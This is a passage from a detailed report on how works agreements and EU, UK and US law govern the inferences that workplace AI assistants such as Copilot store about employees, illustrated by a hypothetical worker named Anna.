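> The assistant may store conclusions about an employee that she has not stated herself only if they fall within categories the works council has approved and do not concern her abilities, health or personality. She may see every entry about her and its source material, and may have any entry permanently deleted without giving reasons or involving her manager. Nobody may use an entry, or an assistant's assessment of her, in a decision about her, and any such decision is void. The employer must report every search of the memories to the council.

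The phrase "or an assistant's assessment of her" is necessary because Copilot can generate an assessment of Anna from her files even if it has stored none. The report on searches should give the date and purpose but not the content, so that council members don't read her entries either. If the law requires the employer to keep a copy of a deleted entry, the agreement would also have to specify who may open it.

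An employer using Copilot could not currently comply with the first sentence, because administrators cannot filter what Copilot infers. The employer would have to switch personalisation off or choose an assistant that lets it keep dictated preferences without the inferences. That is a lot to ask of an employer whose staff like the feature. The parties could instead allow inferences about projects and formatting and let the council test regularly, with invented users, whether notes on ability still appear. Anna would then depend on tests that might miss an entry like hers.

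### An experiment on consultation

Employers often fear that negotiation will take away the benefits of new software. The OECD study *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez) tested this in three German manufacturing firms. Milanez simulated an algorithmic management system and altered it in ways that affected both productivity and the quality of the participants' jobs. This gave workers, managers and works council representatives something specific to discuss.

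The participants agreed on a design that they believed preserved the productivity gains and also improved job quality. This finding rests on their judgement of a simulated system, not on output after a real introduction, and nobody's pay or job depended on the result. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, summarise the result more strongly, writing that consultation preserved productivity gains and improved job quality. Their main argument, which doesn't depend on this result, is that workers who learn of a system shortly before its installation have no real influence, so bargaining must cover its design as well as its introduction. Microsoft finishes much of the design of its assistants before any customer's works council hears of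 them.

The three firms may also be unusually cooperative, since they let researchers stage a negotiation. In the surveys that Ranft and Wannöffel cite, management and council cooperated on AI in only about half of the workplaces. In the others, management did not involve the council regularly, and the two sides disagreed more about monitoring and data protection. The experiment is weak evidence of what consultation would achieve in those workplaces.

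A company could still use the method to test an assistant's memory. It could give volunteers one version that uses only custom instructions and another that also draws inferences, then compare the quality of the answers and what each version recorded about the volunteers. If the answers were about equally good, the employer would have little reason to insist on the inferences, and it would have evidence for its data protection assessment.

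### Delay, cost and vendors' terms

Employers' most common complaint is delay. In its advice to other companies on works councils, Microsoft reports from its own experience that reviews generally take several weeks to several months, though in Germany a tool that raises no concerns goes through on a one-page form in under four weeks. The longer procedure applies to tools, such as an assistant's memory, that track working hours, analyse productivity or could be used to monitor behaviour.

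During a long review, employees may turn to private accounts, where neither the employer nor the council can protect them. A toleration agreement reduces this risk. The council can also approve the assistant immediately with personalisation switched off, and negotiate over memory later. Microsoft advises companies to introduce products feature by feature so that one disputed function does not hold up the rest. Aaron Bjork, one of its product directors, says that "everything we build these days is configurable", and attributes this to works councils. Copilot's memory is an exception, because one switch controls every layer.

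Microsoft's longer form also includes a question about whether a tool could let anyone "other than a direct manager" appraise an employee's performance. Anna worries most about her direct manager, whom this question leaves out. A council that adopts the form for an assistant should add a question about what direct managers can learn from the assistant.

Cost is a more serious objection for small employers, which may have to pay for an outside expert, training and many hours of negotiation to introduce a tool for a few dozen people. Councils have the same problem. The OECD found in a review of Germany that unions and employers' organisations lack AI expertise and the resources to acquire it. Templates save some of this work, though Grasy warns against copying his text unchanged, because the rules have to suit the workplace. The cheapest solution for a small firm is to leave the memory off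 and do without the convenience.

Employers can also say that they don't control the product. Ranft and Wannöffel's template requires the employer to make its AI vendors document every modification and update. A car manufacturer may be able to get this from a large software company, but a firm with 80 employees usually has to accept the standard contract. If it signed the template anyway, it would be promising something only the vendor could deliver.

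Aloisi and De Stefano reply that employers must remain responsible even when a vendor supplies the software, and that vendors should also be accountable for flawed systems. An employer that cannot obtain a safeguard can still decline to use the function. FORBA's template entitles the council to see the relevant passages of vendor contracts, which helps it judge whether the employer has tried to obtain the safeguard.

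Microsoft's German works council could take its objections straight to the engineers, which Anna's council cannot do. Employees at other companies may still benefit, since Microsoft says it uses its councils' criticism to improve the product for all customers. But Microsoft decides which changes to make, and Anna's council can hold only her employer to an agreement.

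## What do the EU's AI and algorithmic-management laws add?

Unlike a works agreement, the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, imposes duties on the vendor as well as on Anna's employer. It distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. For the assistant that wrote "needs help with quantitative work", the provider is Microsoft or Anthropic and the deployer is Anna's employer. Their heaviest duties apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

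### When an assistant becomes high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and point 4 covers employment. It includes recruitment systems, such as software that filters applications. It also includes systems used to decide on working conditions, promotion or dismissal, to assign work according to how people behave or their "personal traits or characteristics", or to track and assess workers' performance and conduct.

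Whether a system is on the Annex III list of high-risk uses depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. German courts instead judge whether software is a monitoring device by what it is able to do. Copilot can therefore need a works council's agreement without being high-risk under EU law. Microsoft sells it for writing, searching and calculating, and Anthropic warns customers not to evaluate individuals with its smart reports. Statements like these keep a general assistant outside Annex III for most of its uses.

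Sales material can also count against a vendor. Microsoft suggests that a product leader ask which team members have the deepest data science skills, which comes close to allocating tasks by personal characteristics. Microsoft could argue that a skill is not a personal trait and that the leader, not the software, assigns the work. The annex doesn't settle which reading is right.

A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares an assessment that a human then makes. But under Article 6(3), this exception is never available to a system that profiles people, and the Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. A draft describing Anna's strengths and weaknesses is profiling, so an assistant intended for drafting appraisals is high-risk, however carefully her manager edits the drafts.

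This rule applies only to uses that are already on the list. Copilot's memory profiles Anna in the GDPR's sense, but giving her better answers is not a listed purpose.

| What the assistant does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checks Anna's spreadsheet | No | Not a listed use |
| Stores the entry so that it can explain formulas at greater length | Probably not | Profiling, but for an unlisted purpose |
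| Suggests staff for a forecasting project from notes on their abilities | Probably, if the vendor or employer intends this use | Allocates tasks by personal characteristics |
| Drafts her appraisal from her chats and emails | Yes, if the vendor or employer intends this use | Evaluates performance, and profiling rules out the exception |

Suppose Anna's manager asks a general assistant to rank his team by ability. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. Anna's employer would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The original vendor normally has to help, unless it clearly ruled out the high-risk use. Anthropic's warning against evaluating individuals probably counts as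 ruling it out, so an employer that ignored the warning would have to document, without Anthropic's help, a system it didn't build.

It is less clear whether one manager's request changes the purpose of a system. A company that forbids such requests could argue that the manager broke its rules, but its case would be much weaker if it knew that managers did this regularly and let them continue.

### What follows for the employer

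Article 26(7) of the AI Act obliges an employer to inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. The works council gets notice but no veto under this article. The Act lets member states protect workers better, so German co-determination still applies. The notice covers the use of the system but not its conclusions about individual workers. Anna would learn that an assistant helps to write appraisals, but she would need to make an access request under the GDPR to find out what it had written about her.

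The employer must also assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The provider must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, disregard its output or stop it. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine produces. A manager who has to write 60 appraisals in a week is likely to have this bias, and an employer that gave him no time to question the drafts would be failing in its oversight duty whatever he decided.

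The AI Act requires employers to give notice and ensure human oversight. They must also follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when a listed system helps to make decisions about them. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Pape writes that employers have only the first two duties, but she is right that providers carry most of the burden.

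Two of the provider's duties would be particularly useful to Anna. The provider of a high-risk system must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and build it to record events automatically. Microsoft currently provides neither error rates nor a log of changes for Copilot's memory. These duties still might not give her the evidence she needs, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether a particular entry is right, and the Act doesn't require a log of which chats led to which conclusion.

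### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an employer bases a decision about them on the output of a listed high-risk system. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

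The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act covers many cases that the GDPR's duty to explain automated decisions may not cover. If Anna's manager weighs an assistant's summary against his own impressions and then refuses her a promotion, Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't apply, but Article 86 can. Where the GDPR entitles her to an explanation, she has to rely on the GDPR instead.

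The employer might reply that the manager read the summary but did not base his decision on it, which is as hard for Anna to disprove as under Article 22. She can also complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Even a good explanation wouldn't change the decision, because Article 86 gives her no right to have it corrected or reviewed. The explanation would mainly help her identify which conclusion to dispute under the GDPR.

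The AI Act gives Anna no right to see her stored entry, have it explained or have it removed unless her employer uses the assistant to evaluate her or assign her work.

### The ban on emotion recognition

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies whether or not the system is high-risk. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

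In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission limits the ban to emotions that a system infers from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a typing rhythm. An assistant that listened to a recording of a Teams meeting and noted that Anna sounded nervous would break the ban. If the assistant drew the same conclusion from the written transcript, the ban would not apply under the Commission's reading. But the ban's wording in Article 5 does not mention biometric data, and the guidelines do not bind the courts, so a judge could read the ban more broadly.

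This distinction makes little sense from an employee's point of view, because a note that she seems anxious is equally embarrassing whether it came from her voice or her words. Office assistants work mainly with words. The ban wouldn't cover "needs help with quantitative work" under any interpretation, because that describes an ability, not an emotion.

### Why the high-risk rules do not apply yet

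The AI Act's employment rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. EU negotiators agreed to the delay in May 2026, mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. The regulation is separate from the stalled proposal to change the GDPR, although both come from the same package.

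The same reform went beyond delay for machinery and removed it from the directly applicable high-risk rules, as *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes. The Commission has until August 2028 to write safeguards for machinery into a separate law. Ståhl and Romani, both officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, imagine a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague, and the driver has no record that would show why. Anna has the same difficulty tracing a false entry, though much less is at stake.

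Article 86 is not in the chapter that the reform postponed, so Anna might argue that she could already demand an explanation. Her employer would reply, probably correctly, that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Even then, the high-risk rules will generally cover products already on the market in December 2027 only after their design changes significantly. Vendors and regulators could easily disagree about whether adding a new kind of memory is such a change.

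### The stricter rules for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 sets much tighter limits on what software may infer about workers. It covers people who get their work through digital platforms, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and that such work has spread to cleaning, care and translation.

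A platform's automated systems may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or process private conversations, including those with other workers or union representatives. Platforms also may not use personal data to infer a worker's health, disability or trade union membership, or collect data while the worker is neither working nor offering to work. These bans apply even when no biometric data is involved and even if the worker consents, so a platform that inferred a courier's mood from text messages would break them.

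The directive also regulates decisions about workers. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, according to Simet and Bacciarelli, and only a human may suspend or dismiss a worker. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) quotes the Commission's list of rights, which includes human review of significant decisions and the ability to contest them. Workers can ask for an explanation of any significant decision that an automated system made or supported. If a worker requests a review, the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her.

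Human review seems to matter in practice. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey was conducted outside the EU and relied on self-reports, but it suggests that automated conclusions often turn out to be wrong when someone checks them. A driver at least notices that the app has locked him out, whereas Anna could lose a project without knowing why.

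Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated systems, and the largest platforms must pay for an expert. This consultation rule would suit software that changes as often as Copilot, because each substantial change requires a new consultation.

Anna has no rights under the directive because she is an ordinary employee. If she checked spreadsheets for clients through a platform instead, she could demand an explanation and a human review once the entry significantly affected her work. None of the bans would have stopped the platform from storing the entry, though, because weakness with numbers is neither an emotion nor an illness.

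### How many states met the deadline

EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to EUobserver figures reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Around ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the requirements. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three states, omitting Lithuania. They list Germany among eight countries that had not published a draft.

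Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions fear some of the governments that missed the deadline will weaken existing labour law when they implement the new one. The Commission can take late states to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers.

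Platform workers still have some protection despite late implementation. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. But the fine came long after the drivers had lost their income, whereas a reviewer required to answer within two weeks could have restored an account.

### The Quality Jobs Act

On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a directive on AI and algorithmic management in all workplaces, which could cover Anna's office. According to Pape, Parliament wanted rules on transparency, human oversight and data protection, and on informing and consulting workers. The Commission replied on 10 March 2026, as its *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026) records. It promised "a legislative act", subject to the consultation of unions and employers. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management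 at work*, a news report on the reply, called the Commission's intentions vague.

The Commission planned to include algorithmic management in a broader Quality Jobs Act. In the first round of consultation, 12 union organisations and 22 employers' organisations responded. The second round ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026 and covered algorithmic management, safety and health, subcontracting, the green and digital transitions, and enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). On algorithmic management, the Commission aimed to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring.

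Unions want a binding law. In reply to the first round, ETUC (2026) demanded legislation on a list of subjects that included AI at work. It later called for a dedicated directive on AI at work, according to industriAll Europe, the federation of industrial unions. ETUC also wants the law to follow a "human in control" principle, under which people, not software, have the final say over workers. When the second round opened, ETUC complained that the Commission often listed non-binding measures as options and that promising to enforce existing rules "just does not cut it", according to a statement that industriAll Europe published.

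Employers see no need for new rules. BusinessEurope (2026), which represents employers' federations across the EU, named ten EU laws that already govern AI at work, including the GDPR, the AI Act and the directive on informing and consulting employees. It argued that new duties would delay the use of AI and widen Europe's productivity gap. It suggested instead a tool that collects the existing requirements in one place, along with money for training and lower compliance costs for small firms. Employers kept this position after the second round. In an October piece for the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?*, Lilliehöök asked for simplification and respect for national labour models.

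Existing law is extensive, as BusinessEurope argues, but it has a gap for entries like Anna's. Of the ten laws listed, the Platform Work Directive doesn't cover her, the AI Act probably doesn't cover the entry, and most of the others deal with subjects such as working time or parental leave. That leaves mainly the GDPR, under which it is still unsettled whether a software-generated opinion of someone's ability can be inaccurate. The directive on consultation would at most entitle her representatives to a discussion.

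BusinessEurope has a better argument when it calls the Platform Work Directive "over-prescriptive" and unsuitable as a benchmark. An app that assigns work to couriers has little need to read their private messages. An office AI assistant is meant to summarise messages, so to obey a ban on processing private conversations, an employer would first have to separate them from work messages. But this supports a differently worded rule for offices rather than no rule. The rule could, for example, ban conclusions about a person's private life or state of mind, whatever their source.

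### The case for a common floor

Aloisi and De Stefano argue that each existing law leaves a different group of workers exposed. The Platform Work Directive covers only platform work, and the AI Act excludes software outside its definition of AI. The GDPR covers personal data in any workplace, but an employer can comply with it and still set unreasonable targets. Aloisi and De Stefano also cite a Eurofound study that links algorithmic performance monitoring to greater strain, exhaustion and work-family conflict.

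They want the Quality Jobs Act to set minimum rights for all sectors and technologies. Workers and their representatives would learn which systems are in use and which data and criteria shape "consequential decisions". Employers would have to assess risks to equality, health, autonomy and collective rights before introducing a system and for as long as they use it. The Act would also ban intrusive surveillance and the monitoring of union activity, entitle workers to independent human review, and require employers to suspend harmful systems.

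Some of this would help Anna considerably. A continuing risk assessment would require her employer to review Copilot again when it gained a new kind of memory. Under a duty to suspend, her employer might have to switch off inferences for everyone while someone investigated a complaint, whereas the GDPR lets her freeze only her own data. Independent review would matter most, because her employer now judges its own assistant's conclusions about her. But the proposed transparency rules cover consequential decisions, so an employer could argue that they do not apply to an entry no manager has used. To close this gap, a law based on the proposal would have to cover conclusions about people as well as decisions.

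Similarly, *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026), from the Finnish news site Demokraatti, reports that workers may not know how a system assesses them or how they could influence its conclusion, and that sometimes even their supervisor can't explain it. Susanna Salovaara, who lobbies in Brussels for two Finnish union confederations, fears that the political climate will weaken the reforms.

An EU survey from October 2026 gives an idea of how many firms a new law might affect. Aloisi and De Stefano report that 42% of the small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies surveyed use AI or algorithmic management, and that 36% named performance monitoring among their current applications. That means about 15% of all surveyed companies monitor performance with these tools if the 36% refers only to companies that use them, and more than a third if it refers to every company surveyed. The survey left out large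 corporations. It probably also misses cases like Anna's, since a firm that bought an assistant for drafting letters is unlikely to report it as performance monitoring.

### When the text is due

The Commission had not published the Quality Jobs Act by early December 2026. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president responsible, had hoped to adopt it early in the month, and Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026) gives 15 December as the planned date. On 1 December, 800 workers rallied about subcontracting outside the Commission's headquarters. The three union federations behind the rally, including EFBWW for building and woodworkers, will judge the Act by whether it contains binding rules on subcontractors and labour agencies. Demands like these will draw attention away from algorithmic management.

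The Act has no text yet, so nobody can say whether it would give Anna any right over her entry. Rules limited to automated decisions and excessive monitoring could easily fail to cover the entry.

The Commission had also not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several, according to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*. Either way, Parliament and the member states would have to agree on the text, and each state would then have to write it into national law. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and the deadline for national laws came five years later. At that pace, a directive proposed in December 2026 would not have to apply in Anna's workplace until the end of 2031.

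## What protects workers in the United Kingdom and the United States?

If Anna worked in London, no workplace body could veto the assistant that recorded "needs help with quantitative work". She would rely mainly on the UK GDPR, the version of the EU regulation that Britain kept after Brexit and has since amended. In most of the United States she would have even less protection, although California's law is close to European law on some points.

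### The UK regulator's guidance on monitoring

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. It covers software that logs keystrokes, takes screenshots or tracks messages. Most of its requirements match those in the EU, such as a lawful basis, the least intrusive means and an impact assessment where the risk is high. The ICO expects employers to ask workers or their representatives for their views during the assessment unless there is a good reason not to, but employers can go ahead even if all of them object.

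Anna could demand a copy of her entry. UK courts still apply the 2017 *Nowak* ruling, which treated an examiner's comments as personal data. But the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 limits the employer's duty to a reasonable and proportionate search, so she should ask specifically for the assistant's memories.

Getting the entry corrected would be harder. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact", so an employer can reply that the note is an opinion. Anna would then have to dispute the facts behind it, for example by showing that the assistant mistook her boss's joke for her own words. The ICO also advises organisations to make clear that a recorded opinion is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose it is. Copilot's statement about her numeracy does neither, so she could at least ask for that information to be added.

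### Automated decisions since 2025

The 2025 Act also replaced Article 22, the rule on automated decisions. The old rule, which still applies in the EU, lets software make significant decisions about people on its own only in exceptional cases. Under the new Articles 22A to 22D, a UK employer can make such decisions on most legal bases, including its legitimate interests, as long as it provides safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health. This is much the same change that the European Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus and that the Council's draft removed.

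The safeguards are similar to the old ones, including Anna's right to contest the decision and have a human intervene. They apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper on workplace monitoring, acknowledges that software meant to support managers can end up making the decisions if human oversight is "token or not exercised in good faith". A manager who pastes 60 summaries into appraisal forms would fit that description. If he reads Anna's entry, compares it with her forecasts and still picks someone else for the project, none of the safeguards apply.

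British courts may consider the *SCHUFA* ruling, which treated a credit score as a decision in itself, but don't have to follow it because it came after Brexit. Ministers can define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement, which could make the test easier or harder for employers to meet.

### The 2026 consultation on surveillance tools

The Labour government promised to make employers consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives before introducing surveillance technology. It left this requirement out of the Employment Rights Act 2025, as Osborne Clarke's *Workplace surveillance technologies* points out, and instead opened a consultation on 8 July 2026. The consultation's proposals cover England, Wales and Scotland.

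The UK government cites a 2025 survey of managers in which one in three organisations monitored employees' digital activity, up from one in five in ICO research from 2023. This comparison is shaky because the ICO asked people whether they believed an employer had monitored them. The government notes that estimates range from 20% to 85%, probably because surveys define monitoring differently.

It offered three options and said it had no settled preference. The mildest is guidance without legal force. Another is a statutory code of practice, which would set standards that employment tribunals take into account. If a worker won a claim such as unfair dismissal, and the employer had unreasonably ignored the code, the tribunal could adjust the compensation by up to 25%. But a worker could not bring a claim solely because the employer broke the code. If Anna lost a project because of the entry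 but kept her job, she would probably have no claim to bring.

The strongest option is a legal duty to consult and negotiate with a view to agreement. The employer would still make the final decision, and if it failed to consult, a tribunal would probably award compensation rather than stop the technology. This duty would be much weaker than German co-determination but much stronger than current law. Employers with at least 50 staff now have to set up general consultation arrangements if 2% of the workforce requests them, and these rules seldom lead to talks about ordinary software.

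The government worries that monitoring tools often arrive gradually, through pilots and updates, as Copilot's memory did, so it may be unclear when a duty to consult begins. It is considering a duty that also covers significant changes to a tool, which would solve this problem if the law defined "significant" well.

It is also unclear whether an assistant's memory counts as monitoring. The consultation defines monitoring technologies as digital tools that employers use to "collect, track, analyse or make decisions" based on information about workers. Read literally, this definition includes an assistant that draws conclusions from Anna's emails. But the questionnaire covers automated performance evaluation and the tracking of location, keystrokes, websites, biometrics, health and video. An employer that bought Copilot for drafting letters could honestly tick "none of the above", so the government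 may not learn from the replies that such profiles exist.

The consultation closed on 30 September 2026. According to Employment Law Worldview, a legal blog, the government will review the responses before deciding whether to regulate. It has said that doing nothing remains "a legitimate outcome", and it wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country.

### Why US federal law leaves employers free

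The United States has no general federal data protection law. The main statute on reading other people's messages, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, bans intercepting messages and accessing stored ones without authorisation, but it has exceptions that suit employers. One applies when a party to the communication has consented, and many employers get consent by having staff accept an IT policy. Another lets the provider of a communications service authorise access to the messages it stores. In 2003 a federal appeals court applied this exception to the insurer Nationwide, which had searched an agent's emails on its own server.

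An employer's promise of privacy may not protect a worker either. In *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), a manager said the company had assured staff that it would keep emails confidential and never use them as grounds for dismissal. It then dismissed him over his emails. A federal court in Pennsylvania rejected his claim, finding that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in messages he sent over the company's system. The European Court of Human Rights, by contrast, found in *Bărbulescu* that a worker's privacy could still be protected even when he knew that private use was banned. If an American employer promised not to search Copilot's memory of Anna and then did so, it would run some risk under state contract law but little under federal privacy law.

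US government employees have slightly more protection than private-sector workers, because the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches applies to public employers. Since 2022, New York has required employers to tell new staff in writing if they monitor email, internet use or phones, and Connecticut and Delaware have similar laws. None of these laws gives employees access to what the employer learns.

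The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 contains the nearest federal equivalent to a right to dispute a profile. If an employer wants to refuse someone a job or promotion because of a report from a background-checking company, it must first give her a copy, and she can dispute errors with that company. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the Act, issued guidance arguing that the Act also covers scores that outside firms calculate from data on workers, but it withdrew the guidance in May 2025. The Act would probably not have covered Anna's entry anyway, because Microsoft stores it on her employer's behalf.

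### Seeing and correcting the entry in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents rights over the data businesses hold about them, and since January 2023 those rights have applied fully to employees. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, intelligence, abilities and aptitudes. Anna's entry, "Needs help with quantitative work", is a conclusion about her ability, so the CCPA describes it more exactly than the GDPR does.

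In March 2022 California's attorney general considered whether a business must disclose inferences it generated itself. According to the law firm WilmerHale (2022), the opinion requires disclosure if the business derived the inference from personal information and uses it to create a profile of the person. Copilot derived the entry from Anna's chats and uses it to adapt its answers to her. An employer's argument that one note is not a profile would be weak when the note is stored with others under her name. The employer could also claim a trade secret but would have to prove it, according to IAPP's *California attorney general offers CCPA opinion on data inferences* (2022). Microsoft's instructions to the model might qualify, but the five words about Anna probably would not.

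Anna's other rights depend on small differences in wording in the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations (CPPA, 2026). The right to correct covers inaccurate information that the business "maintains about the consumer", which includes the entry. The right to delete covers only what the business has collected *from* her. Anna typed the chats but the software wrote the entry, so her employer could argue that she can have only the chats deleted. In Europe, erasure is usually easier to obtain than correction.

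The employer might refuse a correction by saying that searching hidden mailbox folders takes too much effort. The regulations require it to weigh that effort against the effect on the worker, and a lost opportunity counts in the worker's favour. A business that never set up a proper procedure for requests cannot use this excuse.

The regulations also contain a version of the European rule limiting the purposes for which a business can use personal information. The use must be reasonably necessary and proportionate, and it must be one the person could expect when she gave the information, or one compatible with that expectation. Any other use requires her consent. Anna asked for help with a spreadsheet, and she could reasonably say she did not expect the request to influence who joined the forecasting team.

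Since January 2026, some employers have also had to carry out a risk assessment before they use software to infer an employee's ability, aptitude or performance from "systematic observation", meaning methodical and regular or continuous observation. An assistant that goes through someone's emails and chats every day seems to meet this definition, though the agency's examples are mostly physical, such as video recording and location trackers. The employer has to update the assessment within 45 days of a material change, such as a new purpose. But it files only summary information with the agency and doesn't have to consult staff. Anna would probably never see the assessment.

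### California's rules on automated decisions

California employers that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions will have further duties from 1 January 2027 (CPPA, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025). The law firm Littler lists seven kinds of employment decision as significant: hiring, allocation of work, compensation, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination. Choosing staff for a forecasting project is an allocation of work, so Anna would not have to argue, as she would in Europe, that losing the project affected her significantly.

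The definition covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employer can avoid all the duties by meeting these three conditions. A careful manager would meet them easily, but one who copies the assistant's text without checking it would not.

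Where the rules apply, the employer must notify Anna before it uses the software. If she asks, it must explain in plain language why it used the software, how the software processed her information, what the software produced and what part that output played in the decision. The employer can leave out trade secrets. If it used the software on her more than four times in a year, it can summarise the results, which could hide the result that led to her losing the project.

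She can also opt out, but the exceptions remove much of this right. The employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out if she can appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. For decisions on assigning work or setting pay, the employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software only for that purpose, and the software works for it and does not unlawfully discriminate.

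| What happens in California from 2027 | Do the rules on automated decisions apply? | What Anna can demand |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant stores the entry and nobody uses it | No | A copy and a correction under the general rules |
| Her manager reads the entry, reviews her forecasts and decides | No | The same |
| Software picks the forecasting team without human involvement | Yes | Also notice and an explanation; normally no opt-out or appeal |
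| Software decides on her promotion without human involvement | Yes | Also notice, an explanation, and an opt-out or a human appeal |

Anna can base an argument on the condition that the software "works" for its purpose. If the software picked the team partly from notes like hers, the employer would need some reason to believe that people who ask for checks are worse at forecasting. She cannot make this argument in court herself, because the CCPA lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches. But she can file a sworn complaint with the agency, which must tell her in writing what it decides to do and why.

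Many workers have no rights under the Act. The lawyers Argento, Gordon and Ray explain in *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking* that the automated-decision rules generally apply only to medium-sized and large for-profit employers. Government bodies and many non-profits are exempt. Two other state laws partly fill the gap. California's Labor Code lets employees inspect personnel records about their performance and go to court if the employer refuses. That would cover an appraisal that quoted Anna's entry, but perhaps not the entry in its hidden folder. According to the law firm Akin, the state's anti-discrimination rules have expressly covered employment decisions made with automated systems since October 2025. Those rules could help Anna if the assistant had marked her down because of a disability such as dyscalculia.

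California's legislature tried to go further in 2025 with Senate Bill 7, which its supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act". The bill would have required employers to give workers written notice of automated systems, barred them from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone, and let workers request the data behind such decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, calling its restrictions too broad and its notice requirements unfocused, and pointed to the privacy agency's new regulations. Those regulations require notice and an explanation, but they don't forbid an employer to let software dismiss someone. The bill would not have helped with Anna's entry, because it covered decisions, not the conclusions an assistant stores.

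### When a union can demand bargaining

An American employer must bargain with a recognised union over wages, hours and working conditions. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces this duty, decided in *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997) that the duty covers hidden cameras in the workplace. The board compared the cameras to drug tests and lie detectors, which employers also use to investigate staff and which can lead to dismissal. A union could argue that searchable notes on employees' abilities are at least as likely to affect their jobs. The employer would reply that the assistant is a work tool and that the company chooses its own tools. The union would have a stronger argument for bargaining over how the notes are searched and used than over the purchase of the assistant.

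The duty to bargain is much weaker than a German works council's veto. The employer must negotiate in good faith, but if talks deadlock it can impose its final offer. It may not have to negotiate if the union has given up its right to bargain in a general clause on management's powers. The board has changed its test for such clauses at least twice since 2019. The union can also demand information it needs for bargaining, which could include what the assistant stores and who can search it.

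As in Germany, the consequences of monitoring may stand even after the monitoring is ruled unlawful. The brewer Anheuser-Busch installed hidden cameras without bargaining and disciplined employees for misconduct it had filmed. The board found the installation unlawful, but in 2007 it refused to reverse the discipline because the employees had broken the rules. Anna would have a stronger case than the brewery workers because she did nothing wrong, but she would have to prove that the entry was the reason for her treatment.

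Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to a union, but the National Labor Relations Act also protects the right of non-union employees to act together over working conditions. In an October 2022 memo, Jennifer Abruzzo, general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, urged the board to presume that an employer breaks this law if its monitoring and automated management, taken as a whole, would tend to keep a reasonable employee from organising. If the employer's business needs outweighed employees' rights, it would normally still have to tell staff which technologies it used, why, and what it did with the information.

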